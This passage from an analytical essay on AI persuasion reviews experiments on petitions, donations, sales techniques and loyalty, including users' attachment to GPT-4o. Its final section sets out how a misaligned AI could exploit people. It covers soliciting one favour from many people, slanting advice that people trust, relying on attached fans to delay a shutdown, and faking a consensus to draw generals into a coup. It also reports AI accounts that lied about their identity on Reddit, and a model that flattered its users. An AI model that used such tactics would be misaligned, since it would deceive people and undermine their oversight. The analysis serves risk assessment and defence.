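The effects on signing also varied too little to make a good test. In the second experiment, even the weakest strategy had more than two thirds of the effect of the best one. The differences between strategies were larger than chance would explain, but in the first experiment each of the 15 combinations had only about 430 people. Chance could have moved each combination's result by nearly five points either way, enough to hide a pattern in effects that differed by two or three points.

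A correlation across conversations is different from a correlation across people, so it would be wrong to infer that someone's opinion of a petition has no bearing on whether they sign it. The people who responded most to the request were those who already agreed. The researchers also asked whether people supported the petition, not how they felt about signing it. Davidson and Jaccard's study of birth control suggests that a question about signing might have predicted signatures better.

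The setting may have made the strategies look more similar than they would elsewhere. Participants had set aside paid time for the study, and the petition was one click away when the conversation ended. They had no time to forget it and didn't have to look for it, so helping them remember or plan could add little. Outside a study, where a supporter might have to act days later, planning could have a much larger advantage over facts. All the effects might also be much smaller, because few people would start the conversation.

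For these reasons, the experiments are good evidence that signing can change a lot without a large change in attitude. In the second experiment, support for the petition rose by only 0.15 standard deviations, while signing rose by nearly 20 points. The experiments are much weaker evidence that attitudes and actions are unrelated.

### Donations from a £1 bonus

The study in which AI beat elite debaters at changing opinions also included an experiment on charitable giving. Hackenburg and colleagues had 2,888 people exchange messages with Claude Opus 4.6, a professional canvasser, or an AI that discussed something non-political. Each person then chose how much of a £1 bonus to donate to Save the Children. The 18 canvassers came from a British firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. The researchers told Claude to explain what individual donations achieve.

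Claude raised donations by 21.3 percentage points of the bonus, or about 21p per person, compared with the control group. The canvassers raised them by 6.6 points. The share of people who donated was 6 percentage points higher after talking to Claude than after talking to a canvasser, and those who donated gave about 13p more on average.

It isn't clear what made Claude more effective. Participants rated it higher than the canvassers on all seven psychological mechanisms the researchers measured. The largest difference was in how much the conversation helped them plan when and how to give, though Claude had been told to use a different strategy. People who had decided to donate may simply have rated everything about the conversation more highly.

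We can learn little about costly acts from whether people give away a few pence they have only just received. The canvassers' firm had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors, or about £36.50 each, which is more than 36 times the largest possible gift in the experiment. Someone who happily gives away 60p of a bonus may refuse to set up a monthly payment, and would almost certainly think harder before doing so. Hackenburg and colleagues call the donation "low-stakes" and say that AI's persuasiveness may differ for larger or recurring gifts. Canvassers might also do better in person, where they are harder to ignore.

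About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and the same choice. Neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second decision, so there is no sign that the conversations created regular donors. But Save the Children could keep the first donation whatever the donor thought of it by the autumn, whereas someone who changes a person's opinion loses what they gained if the change fades.

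### Small requests and definite plans

Getting people to make increasingly specific commitments is a version of an old sales technique called the foot in the door. The persuader starts with a request so small that almost everyone agrees to it, then asks for something larger.

In the classic 1966 study, Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked California householders to display a small sign about safe driving. About two weeks later, a different person asked them to put a large, ugly "Drive Carefully" billboard on their front lawn. Of those who had agreed to the small sign, 76% accepted the billboard, compared with 17% of people who had received no earlier request. Nearly half of the people first asked to sign a petition about keeping California beautiful also accepted, although the petition had nothing to do with driving.

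Doing a small favour can make people more likely to agree to a large one. According to Burger (1999), in *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure*, several processes can contribute to this effect. People may infer from having helped once that they are the sort of person who helps, or they may want to act consistently with what they have already done. But they may also resent the pressure and refuse.

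Later studies found much smaller effects. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* (1984), a meta-analysis, found a correlation of only 0.17 between using the technique and getting agreement, even under the best conditions. If half of all the people asked agreed, a correlation of that size would mean that about 59% of those who received a small request first agreed, compared with 41% of the others. The technique worked only for requests that would help other people or society, so it suits charities better than razor companies. *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* describes attempts to repeat Freedman and Fraser's experiment. The technique worked in Ukraine but not in Poland in 2003, and had no significant effect in either country in 2013.

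Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999), in *When Manipulation Backfires*, found that a small request made people more likely to accept a larger one, except when the same person made the larger request immediately. An AI that escalates within one conversation is making its larger request immediately. This strategy still raised signing by 20.6 points in the petition experiments, but the average strategy raised it by 19.7, so the escalation may have added very little. The AI also asked people to state values and intentions, which is different from asking for one favour and then immediately another.

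A petition can be the small request that comes before a larger one. Gueguen and Jacob (2001), in *Fund-Raising on the Web*, emailed 1,008 people an invitation to visit a humanitarian organisation's website, and asked some of them to sign a petition before asking for a donation. Those people responded better to the donation request than people who were asked for money straight away.

Making a definite plan helps people who already want to act. Psychologists use the term "implementation intention" for a plan that links a situation to an action, such as "If I've just finished breakfast on Saturday, then I'll fill in my postal ballot." Breakfast then serves as the reminder, so the person doesn't have to choose a time or rely on remembering the ballot later. *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement*, a meta-analysis of 94 tests, found that such plans helped people achieve their goals by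 an average of 0.65 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of a group to about the 74th percentile. Later tests suggest that plans work better for people who are highly motivated to begin with, and someone who opposes a petition has no use for a plan to sign it.

### A signature and a razor

Signing an online petition is a political act, but in most respects it is more like buying a razor than leaving a political party. It is free, takes a minute, and doesn't require the signer to give up an earlier commitment. Friends needn't find out, and the main consequence of a mistake is some unwanted email. Someone mildly in favour may sign because the page is open and an AI has just asked, much as the e-book readers chose one of several books they might have enjoyed. In both cases, a persuader who arrives at the right moment can get a person to act if that person has no strong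 reason to refuse.

The same act can be socially risky for someone else. Laura Paler, Leslie Marshall and Sami Atallah found that people in Lebanon were less willing to sign a petition against sectarian politics if they had to do so publicly. A party member who publicly signs a petition against the party's leader may lose friends over it, and a persuader can't remove that risk by making the form shorter.

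Persuading someone to do a small act is also easier than converting them because the effect doesn't have to last. The library campaign needs each supporter for one minute before the deadline, and it doesn't matter if they forget the petition by the following week. A party needs its converts to vote for it again in four years, after hearing from its opponents the whole time.

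## Which selling techniques carry over to beliefs and loyalties

Most selling techniques have some counterpart in politics or religion. A link and a deadline, for example, brought in most of the library's signatures, and shops use much the same methods to sell razors. But in politics and religion, these techniques may change only what people do, or what they think about one policy, without changing their loyalties.

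| Technique | On a purchase | On a belief or loyalty |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults and placement | Shoppers take the product at eye level or the option already ticked | Putting a candidate first on the ballot |
| Repetition | Shoppers notice a name they have seen before | Repeating a claim until it sounds true |
| Endorsers | A sports star makes a razor appealing | A newspaper or party leader backs a candidate or policy |
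| Scarcity | "Only two left" hurries the buyer | A deadline, or the appeal of a view that someone has banned |
| Social proof and social pressure | A bestseller list shows what others chose | Telling people how their neighbours act, or telling the neighbours how they act |
| Personal targeting | Running shoes for runners | Arguments fitted to a voter's values |
| Information | A test found that the razor shaves closer | Evidence about a policy or a party's record |
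| Continuing relationship | A shopkeeper the buyer has known for years | Years of meetings, meals and friendships |

### Defaults, placement and repetition

A default is what people get if they do nothing. In 2001, the economists Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied an American company that had begun enrolling new employees in its retirement plan automatically. About 86% of them took part, compared with 49% of employees hired shortly before, who had to sign up. Many of the extra savers may have had no opinion of the plan before or afterwards.

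Automatic enrolment is a nudge, a change in how someone presents a choice that leaves the options and their prices the same. Nudges have smaller effects in practice than academic journals suggest. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared journal studies with 126 trials, covering 23 million people, from two of the largest American "nudge units", which test nudges for governments. The average nudge raised the share of people taking the desired action by 8.7 percentage points in the journal studies and 1.4 points in the units' trials. If everyone assigned a nudge received it, those averages imply that nudges persuaded about 12% and 2%, respectively, of the people who would not otherwise have acted.

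DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, which distorts results most when studies are small, because small studies are more likely to produce striking results by chance. In the first version of their paper (2020), they also compared the results with forecasts. Most forecasters overestimated the effects of the government nudges, but people who worked on nudges professionally were almost exactly right. *Scaling Nudges* (2025) notes that results have also been inconsistent from trial to trial. One of the two units mostly rewrote letters and emails for city governments, so these averages are a better guide to reminders than to automatic enrolment.

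The top of the ballot is the closest thing in politics to a good shelf position. California orders candidates by a randomly drawn alphabet, which let Daniel Ho and Kosuke Imai measure the effect of being listed first in elections between 1978 and 2002. In general elections, it helped minor-party candidates and candidates for nonpartisan offices, but had no clear effect for Democrats and Republicans. In primaries, where every candidate belongs to the same party, it helped almost everyone. So placement seems to affect votes when people have no party label to go by. It isn't always powerful in shops either, since listing sponsored e-books first hardly changed what people chose.

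Repetition has a mixed record even in advertising. DellaVigna and Gentzkow describe tests in the 1960s in which the brewer Anheuser-Busch varied its advertising from place to place. Sales rose both where it advertised more and where it advertised less, so the company cut advertising in most of its markets.

Repetition makes claims more believable. In 2018, Gordon Pennycook, Tyrone Cannon and David Rand reported that people who had seen a false news headline once were more likely to judge it accurate when they saw it again, even if it conflicted with their politics. The effect was small, and it disappeared for absurd claims, such as "the earth is a perfect square."

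Persuading someone that a headline is plausible is very different from persuading them to change parties. In the 1940s, researchers led by Paul Lazarsfeld interviewed the same American voters repeatedly during presidential campaigns. As DellaVigna and Gentzkow recount, most became surer of their original views. Very few changed sides, and those who saw the most campaigning were, if anything, the least likely to do so. That last pattern doesn't prove that repetition strengthens loyalty, because committed partisans already pay more attention to campaigns.

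### Endorsers and scarcity

The sports stars in the razor experiment helped only when students had little reason to think about the razor. Political endorsers can influence more attentive people, because an endorsement may contain real information. DellaVigna and Gentzkow review a study of newspaper endorsements in the 2000 presidential election. The New York Times's expected endorsement of Al Gore raised his support among the voters studied from 75.0% to 75.5%, a persuasion rate of 2.0%. A more surprising endorsement in Denver raised support from 52.0% to 55.1%, a persuasion rate of 6.5%. Readers apparently gave less weight to an endorsement that the paper would have made regardless of the candidate's merits.

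Endorsements from party leaders can work best on their most loyal supporters. In January 2017, Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope asked Americans about policies on which Donald Trump had taken both sides at different times, so they could truthfully attribute either position to him. Republicans became more likely to support whichever position they were told Trump held, liberal or conservative. Strong Republicans were among the most responsive.

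Loyalty can make opinions easier to change if the message comes from the right person. A party leader can use that loyalty to change supporters' minds about a policy, but an outsider can't, and it would be little help in persuading the same supporters to leave the party.

The evidence on scarcity is thinner. In a 1975 experiment by Stephen Worchel and colleagues, people found biscuits more desirable, though not tastier, when they came from a jar of two rather than a jar of ten. Something similar can happen with opinions when an authority restricts them. In another of Worchel's experiments, students at the University of North Carolina became more opposed to mixed dormitories after learning that the authorities would ban a speech against them, even though the students hadn't heard the speech.

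A persuader can make a view more appealing by claiming that someone is suppressing it. Deadlines also work well for getting signatures and votes, but they give people little reason to adopt a political belief such as socialism. Claims of limited stock don't carry over to party membership, because a party can't run out of memberships.

### What neighbours can see

Social proof is the tendency to take other people's choices as a guide. In 2006, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts let more than 14,000 people listen to songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. When people could see how often others had downloaded each song, the popular songs became more popular, and a song's quality became a worse predictor of its success.

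Part of the effect may come from what people infer from others' choices. In a fundraising experiment that DellaVigna and Gentzkow review, fundraisers sent letters asking for donations to a university computer laboratory and stating how much the appeal had already raised. The share of people who gave was 3.7% when that amount was small and 8.2% when it was large. DellaVigna and Gentzkow think donors took the larger sum as a sign of a better cause.

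Social pressure adds the threat that others will find out what you did. J-PAL's *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout in the United States* reports the results of four letters that Alan Gerber, Donald Green and Christopher Larimer sent before the 2006 Michigan primary. A letter that only appealed to civic duty raised turnout by 1.8 percentage points. One that also said researchers were studying whether the recipients voted raised it by 2.5 points, one that listed the household's own voting record raised it by 4.9, and one that listed the neighbours' records as well raised it by 8.1. The last letter cost $1.93 for each extra vote, compared with about $20 for a typical canvassing campaign.

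The effect lasted longer than most effects of political persuasion. Households that received the neighbours letter were also more likely to vote that November and in two primaries in 2008, though not in the 2008 presidential election. Many phoned to ask for no more letters. Other researchers tried the letter before a hotly contested recall election and found a smaller but still sizeable effect, about the same whether the wording was partisan or neutral.

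None of the Michigan letters recommended a candidate, and the experiment measured only whether people voted, so it gives no evidence that anyone's preferences changed. A letter couldn't apply the same pressure to the choice of candidate, because American states publish who voted but not whom they voted for. A stranger who wants people to change parties would also compete with pressure from friends and relatives, who mostly want them to stay. Social pressure therefore carries over well to visible actions, but an outsider can't easily use it against a loyalty that the person's own friends share.

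### Personal targeting and information

Targeting can mean choosing whom to contact or choosing what to say to them. Choosing whom to contact helps both shops and political campaigns, and Working America won more votes per conversation when it first tested which groups responded. There is much weaker evidence that tailoring the message to the person helps.

In 2017, Sandra Matz and colleagues reported that Facebook advertisements matched to people's personalities got up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched ones. One beauty advertisement for extraverts, for example, showed a woman dancing in a crowd. Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected that Facebook's own system had chosen which users saw each advertisement, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Personalising AI conversations about politics has made them little more persuasive. In 2013,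 Eitan Hersh and Brian Schaffner found that voters penalised candidates whose appeals were aimed at a group the voters didn't belong to, so a mistargeted appeal can also reduce support.

Information carries over better than any other technique in the table, at least to beliefs. It helps sell unfamiliar products, and it is the main way AI systems have changed opinions on policy and conspiracy theories. The same facts change loyalties much less. For example, Trump's supporters accepted a fact-check and went on supporting him.

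Even when money is at stake, an irrelevant detail can sway buyers about as much as the price. DellaVigna and Gentzkow describe a South African lender that randomly varied its letters to 53,194 former customers. Adding a photograph of a woman to the letter raised the share who applied for a loan from 8.5% to 9.1%. Cutting the monthly interest rate from 6.5% to 4.5% had about the same effect.

### Why persuasion rates don't rank audiences

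The persuasion rate seems to be a simple way to check whether voters are harder to persuade than shoppers. These are some of the rates DellaVigna and Gentzkow calculated.

| Audience | Message | Action | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumers | Loan letter with a photograph of a woman | Applying for a loan | 0.7% |
| Consumers | 17 clothing catalogues instead of 12 | Buying something | 4–7% |
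| Donors | Letter | Giving to a computer laboratory | 4–8% |
| Donors | Doorstep visit | Giving to an out-of-state charity | 11.0% |
| Donors | Doorstep visit | Giving to a university centre | 29.7% |
| Voters | One to three pieces of mail | Turning out | 1.0% |
| Voters | Phone calls | Turning out | 4.5–20.4% |
| Voters | Access to an independent Russian television station | Voting for parties opposed to Vladimir Putin | 7.7% |
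| Voters | Free subscription to The Washington Post | Voting Democratic | 19.5% |

The higher persuasion rates for voters may not mean that they are easier to persuade than shoppers. Several of these rates are for turnout, so they reflect mobilisation rather than a change of mind. The figure for The Washington Post comes from about a thousand people who reported their own votes. In the same experiment, a subscription to the right-leaning Washington Times also seemed to make people more Democratic, though not significantly, so the large estimate for one of the papers may be due to chance.

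Persuasion rates also depend on what researchers know about who received the message. In the university campaign, 36.3% of households opened the door and 10.8% gave money. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a persuasion rate of 29.7%. The calculations for the computer laboratory letters and the catalogues assume that every recipient read them. If only a third of recipients had opened the laboratory letters, the better letter's persuasion rate would be about 25% instead of 8.2%, and most of the advantage of home visits would disappear.

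DellaVigna and Gentzkow warn that the rate varies with the quality of the message, the persuader's incentives and what the audience already believed. It is also an average over a whole campaign, so it doesn't predict the effect of one more letter. The actions in the table cost different amounts and happened over periods ranging from a few minutes to a year. To compare audiences properly, an experimenter would have to send the same people equally good messages about a razor and a political party, and wait equally long to see what they did.

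### Slow results and people who argue back

Advertisers can test their techniques much faster than political parties can, because sales change faster than loyalties. DellaVigna and Gentzkow describe a health-care referral service whose television advertisements gave viewers a number to call. One more advertisement in an hour brought in about one more call, so a company like that can compare two advertisements in an afternoon. A party that wants lifelong supporters has to wait through several elections and then rely on what people say about how they voted, because the ballot is secret. Over ten years, an advertiser that runs a test every week can learn from 520 results, while a party that waits two years for each result can learn from five.

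Campaigns run faster tests. In *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues analysed 146 experiments on campaign advertisements. They found small but useful differences in how persuasive the advertisements were, but common theories of persuasion were little help in predicting which would do best. These tests measure what viewers say in a survey, which may have little to do with how they vote months later.

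Kalla and Broockman found that the effects of early contact fade before election day, so early results can also mislead a campaign. For example, volunteers for Barack Obama's re-election campaign attempted about 350,000 persuasive phone calls across 19 states. A few days later, the calls seemed to have raised Obama's share of the vote by 5 percentage points. Most of that effect remained after six to ten weeks, but it was no longer detectable in a survey twelve weeks after the calls.

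An AI would have the same problem. Meta could train its advertising model on a great many clicks, but no comparable record exists of people whose party loyalty changed and stayed changed. Loyalty to a chatbot is an exception, since the company can see every day who comes back and which replies they like. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model flatter users excessively. It later said that it had started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, and that this had probably contributed to the flattery.

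Audiences also learn faster from some choices than others. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss difficult questions, mostly in subjects such as physics and probability, with an AI adviser. In the early conversations, some advisers always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one. When people found out the correct answer after each conversation, they later followed the helpful adviser 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without that feedback, they followed the helpful adviser 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%, a difference that was not significant.

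A razor buyer, like the people who found out the answers, soon learns whether the choice was good. Someone who takes an AI's advice about trade policy may never learn whether it was right. This makes it harder for a voter to recognise a bad adviser, so slow feedback can help a political persuader as well as hinder one. Jones and colleagues also found that people relied heavily on AI advisers from the first conversation, and that experience mainly lowered their trust in bad ones. A long relationship may therefore add less to an AI's influence over factual questions than one might expect, although the evidence comes from only five short conversations.

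The other large difference is that political persuasion provokes replies. Rival companies seldom contact a customer to dispute a razor purchase, but a partisan who starts repeating the other side's arguments will hear objections from friends. Even a short warning can matter. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports an experiment in which 3,208 Americans talked to an AI that argued against their views on housing or other political topics. Before the conversation, some read a few sentences saying that AI systems can be "prompted" to persuade and may present only one side. The warning cut the change in their opinions by about half (plausible range 37% to 60%), with no significant effect on their trust in AI generally. Adding which way the AI would argue to the warning made no detectable difference.

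In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, by contrast, a general warning about bias had no detectable effect. The wording may explain the different results, since a biased source can still be honest, whereas people who expect someone to try to persuade them have a reason to look for what is missing. Few experiments on AI persuasion include opponents who could keep repeating such a warning.

### Overturning a loyalty and forming a new one

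To turn a committed Republican into a committed Democrat, a persuader would have to end one loyalty and create another. Creating a loyalty in someone who has none should be easier, because no friends, memories or habits tie that person to the other party, but even this seldom happens quickly.

In the early 1960s, the sociologists John Lofland and Rodney Stark studied a small religious group on the American west coast that belonged to the Unification Church, a movement founded in Korea by Sun Myung Moon. They concluded that converts typically had long-standing problems, looked for religious answers and already thought of themselves as seekers. These converts met the group at a turning point, such as after losing a job or moving to a new city. They then became friends with members, had few close ties outside the group or let those ties weaken, and spent a lot of time with other believers.

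Lofland and Stark noticed that some people became close to members before they accepted the group's beliefs. In their account, the argument for the new faith matters less than who makes it. The study had no comparison group of similar people who never joined, so it can't show that all the conditions they proposed for conversion are necessary. In a 1980 study of converts to a Buddhist movement, David Snow and Cynthia Phillips found good support only for the importance of friendships with members and intensive contact with them.

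By the 1970s, newspapers and worried parents were accusing the Unification Church of brainwashing its recruits. Eileen Barker, a British sociologist, tested the accusation by following about a thousand people who went to the church's residential workshops around London in 1979. About nine in ten never joined, and two years later no more than one in twenty were full-time members. Barker estimated that at least 999 in every 1,000 people who visited one of the church's centres in 1979 had no lasting involvement.

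The workshops combined several of the techniques in the table, including new friends, long lectures and a community that visibly agreed. The guests were also unusually receptive, because they had been interested enough to come. These were good conditions for any method that could reliably create deep loyalty in a few days. But a movement can still grow with a small success rate, as long as it finds enough people and keeps those who join.

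Longer contact can change a political loyalty. In the 1930s, the psychologist Theodore Newcomb studied the students of Bennington College in Vermont. Most came from well-off conservative families, but their teachers and the older students were liberal. In a poll before the 1936 presidential election, 62% of first-year students preferred the Republican, compared with 15% of those in their last two years. Later studies found that many of the students Newcomb had studied were still liberal decades afterwards. They had spent years in a community where changing their views won them friends instead of losing them, though this may not explain the whole shift, because they had chosen the college and the Depression changed many people's politics.

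### Attachment that comes from use

People can become attached to a product without anyone trying to convert them. In 2012, Bart Bronnenberg, Jean-Pierre Dubé and Matthew Gentzkow studied the grocery purchases of Americans who had moved between states. About 60% of the difference between the old and new states' brand choices disappeared as soon as people moved, presumably because they adapted to what local shops offered and promoted. Half of the remaining difference was still there twenty years later. Advertising in the old state may have helped form these preferences, but it can't easily explain why they lasted for decades after people had left.

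People may not know how attached they are to a product until a company takes it away. In 1985, Coca-Cola replaced its usual drink with a sweeter one that had done better in taste tests with nearly 200,000 people. So many customers objected that the company brought the original back within three months. It had tested which drink people liked more, but not how they would feel about losing the old one. In 2010, C. Whan Park and colleagues found that people's attachment to a brand, the sense that it is connected to themselves, predicted their actual purchases better than the strength of their attitude toward it.

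OpenAI made the same discovery in August 2025, when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work and had preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth".

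Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, examined 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days. In about 27% of them, users expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and in 13% they described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. One user had named the chatbot Rui and wrote that "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Users demanded rights or fair treatment in 28% of the posts that mentioned losing a choice, compared with 15% of the others. Grief was not reliably more common in the posts that mentioned losing a choice. Some of the anger may therefore have been a reaction to having something taken away, as with the banned speech, rather than a sign of deep attachment.

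The campaign continued long after that first shock. Wu collected 61,846 posts up to March 2026. Among the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its replies, and 28% the lack of an equivalent. Only 2.3% of all the posts Wu could interpret were mainly about alternatives. These users acted more like the motorcyclist who will have no other make than like a razor buyer, who picks another brand when the usual one disappears.

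The users attached to GPT-4o were a small minority. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Campaigners replied that the system had been switching people to newer models automatically and that free users couldn't choose GPT-4o at all, so the figure partly reflects the power of a default. Jones and colleagues cite a figure of more than 700 million weekly ChatGPT users, so even 0.1% could be hundreds of thousands of people. But most users had moved to newer models without joining any protest, which suggests that they had used GPT-4o out of habit rather than loyalty.

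Some of the rest were loyal by any ordinary standard. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), from a Chinese technology outlet, describes a campaign that was still active in October 2026. The campaigners had first demanded GPT-4o's return, then the publication of its weights, and finally just a promise not to delete them. Other models have prompted similar but milder reactions. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that users found GPT-4o's replacement cold, and Blake's *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (2026) describes fans of that model calling its successor inferior in November 2026.

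Nobody had to argue these users into their attachment, and OpenAI was promoting the replacement. GPT-4o was available at any hour, replied warmly and was already part of their routines. Some described it as their main comfort when they were depressed or anxious. That resembles the friendship and frequent contact that Lofland and Stark described, except that these users didn't have to give up a party, a faith or any friends. The case is therefore good evidence that people can become loyal to an AI, but almost no evidence that an AI could overturn a loyalty they already hold.

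The posts can't show how common such attachment is or what caused it. Wu's posts came from 6,270 accounts and Lai's from only 381, and people who post about a model are likely to be among its keenest users. Neither study measured whether attached users had adopted GPT-4o's opinions on other subjects. Fewer people showed their support when it took more effort. By October 2026, 23,930 people had signed the main petition to keep GPT-4o available, which began before the model was first removed. Only thirty-odd people attended a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco.

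## What a misaligned AI would need people to do

The GPT-4o campaigners put pressure on OpenAI without changing any loyalty they already had. If an AI can benefit from people's actions in that way, it may not matter much whether it could also turn a Republican into a Democrat. A dangerous AI may not need to change entrenched beliefs or loyalties, although the argument that an AI's ability to sell products makes it dangerous assumes that it would.

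A misaligned AI pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Whatever those aims are, it might seek money, computing power or less supervision, all of which people control for now. How much it would have to change people's minds depends on what it needs them to do.

### Five kinds of help

| What the AI needs | Cost to the person | Prior commitment | People needed | Closest evidence |
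|---|---|---|---|---|
| One small favour from someone with access or money | A few minutes, but possibly a job if it goes wrong | Workplace rules | Any one of many | Petitions and small donations |
| Routine acceptance of its advice | Nothing at the time | None, beyond a habit of relying on it | One to millions | Purchases |
| Public defence by attached users | Some time, and perhaps some ridicule | Loyalty to the AI itself | Hundreds or thousands | Loyalty to GPT-4o |
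| A decision by a few officials or executives | Reputation or career | Duties, allies and public positions | A few, often particular people | Very little; opinion experiments are a poor guide |
| Acquiescence by a majority | Usually nothing | Anything from none to strong | Millions | Policy opinions |

A clerk can pay an invoice because an AI assistant marked it as urgent without having any opinion about AI. Signing a petition is similar, since conversations with AI made people much more likely to sign but hardly changed what they thought. But the petitions were legal and came from real organisations, so someone who would sign one might still refuse to skip a check at work. Linch has a similar doubt about the donation experiment, in which people gave away only fractions of a pound. The same concern applies to people who supervise AI systems.

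Most experiments also don't let the AI lie freely, as a misaligned AI might. Linch describes an exception, in which researchers in Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their views. The accounts were better at changing minds than about 98% of the forum's users. Some lied about who they were, including one that posed as a trauma counsellor. In a test by OpenAI, contractors had rated GPT-4o's written arguments better than only about 78% of human ones. The lies may not explain the difference, since the Reddit figure is based on changed minds and the OpenAI figure on ratings of quality. Linch still gives the Reddit result extra weight, because an AI trying to seize power would probably lie too.

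People need even less persuasion to accept advice. Someone who has had hundreds of good answers from an AI will reasonably stop checking most of them, and a misaligned system could then slant an important one, such as advice on which supplier to choose. The e-book readers relied on their chatbot in much the same way. A system that did this widely would be more likely to be caught. If people carefully check 5% of the answers they get, and a careful check always finds the problem, one slanted answer has a 95% chance of going unnoticed, but the chance that 20 all go unnoticed is 36%.

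Public defence is the only kind of help in the table that depends on loyalty, but this loyalty is new and can develop through ordinary use. The GPT-4o campaign gave users about six more months with the model, which might be enough for a system that only needed to postpone a shutdown.

Officials and executives are harder to persuade. They have more to lose, and they often employ people whose job is to find fault with proposals. We can learn little about them from experiments on AI persuasion, because the participants are members of the public with no comparable power. Still, an official may have no firm view on whether to approve a particular data centre. Persuading that official would be more like persuading voters on an obscure ballot measure than changing a partisan's mind.

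People can also change what they do because of what they expect others to do. *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (Linch, 2026) gives the example of convincing a general that all the other generals support a coup. Suppose each of ten generals would join only if they expected at least six of the others to. If they all expect the rest to stay loyal, nobody joins. If someone convinces each of them that the other nine have agreed, all ten join, and the false claim becomes true. None of them has changed their opinion of the government. The plan could fail, though, if the generals spoke honestly to each other first.

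A misaligned AI would find it very hard to get a majority to acquiesce if people had to vote for something they opposed. Suppose 60% of a country's 10 million adults object to letting AI systems run some public service. To win a referendum in which everyone voted, an AI would have to convert more than a million of those six million opponents. That is unlikely, because only small shifts in opinion remain months after people talk to an AI.

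But governments make most decisions without a referendum, and most people who object to a decision never write a letter or join a protest. If 2% of the opponents would normally do so, that is 120,000 people. The AI might only need to make some of them unsure enough to wait, even if the other 5.9 million still objected in private.

A dangerous AI would need to change entrenched beliefs for some plans, such as winning a referendum on a divisive question or recruiting an official who is firmly opposed, but not to get a favour, a slanted piece of advice or a protest by its fans. An AI's failure to convert partisans is therefore not very reassuring. The petition and donation results don't establish the danger either, because nobody has measured how often people will risk their jobs to do something for an AI.

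### When one success is enough

An AI that needs a single favour can fail with almost everyone it asks. Suppose that 2% of people would comply with a certain request, and that the AI approaches 100 people independently. The chance that they all refuse is 0.98^100, or about 13%, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%

A campaign that won over 2% of the people it talked to might give up. Most persuasion experiments report the average effect on a group, which is therefore a poor guide to the risk from a misaligned AI.

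The 2% figure is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. If only 0.2% of people would comply, the chance that at least one of 100 people does so falls to 18%. But an AI can hold many conversations at once, and asking 1,000 people would raise the chance to 86%.

The calculation also assumes that people's answers are independent, which they often won't be. Colleagues have the same training and warn each other. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a company has already warned its staff about such requests, in which case none would comply, and that otherwise 4% would. The average compliance rate is still 2%, but the chance of at least one success among 100 people drops from 87% to 49%.

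People can also report the request. Suppose 2% comply, 5% report it and 93% do neither, and that the AI asks one person at a time until somebody complies or reports. The 93% only prolong the process, so the chance that compliance comes first is

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.05) ≈ 29%

The AI would approach about 14 people on average before one of them complied or reported it. Either doubling the share who report or halving the share who comply would cut its chance of success to 17%. An organisation that can't make its staff harder to persuade may therefore do just as well by making it easier for them to report.

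A report helps only if somebody acts on it in time. If people act on one report in four, the chance that someone complies before an effective report rises to 62%. An AI could also approach all 100 people at once, so that no report could stop the other requests. It would then have the original 87% chance of getting the favour, but a 99% chance of being reported at least once. Its chance of getting the favour without being reported would be about 0.5%. Those reports would protect people only if the favour could be undone, as a bank might reverse a payment.

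The odds are very different when the AI can't choose who helps it. The table uses a 2% compliance rate throughout and leaves out reports.

| What the AI needs | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Any one of 100 people | 87% |
| One particular person | 2% |
| At least five members of a committee of nine | About 1 in 2.7 million |
| A majority of 100 people | Effectively zero |

Asking one particular person 100 times is less likely to work than asking 100 people once, because someone who has refused is likely to refuse again and to become suspicious. Even if each member of the committee independently had a 30% chance of agreeing, the AI would get its five votes only about 10% of the time. Members influence one another, so persuading a respected chair could win several votes, but the AI would then depend on one particular person, who may be firmly opposed.

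A large group is therefore easier to exploit when any one member can grant the favour, and harder when many must agree. This is an old reason for requiring two signatures on a large cheque. If each signatory independently has a 2% chance of agreeing to a bad payment, the chance that both agree is 0.04%.

### Superhuman manipulation

Linch, who writes for the research organisation Forethought, thinks many people in AI safety underrate persuasion. Linch considers superhuman manipulation a key ability in many of the earliest and most likely routes to an AI takeover, in which AI systems would gain control over society against people's wishes. By "superhuman", Linch means clearly better than the best humans in several important ways, such as being better than Bill Clinton at politics or Zhou Enlai at diplomacy. An AI could meet this standard without finding words that nobody could resist.

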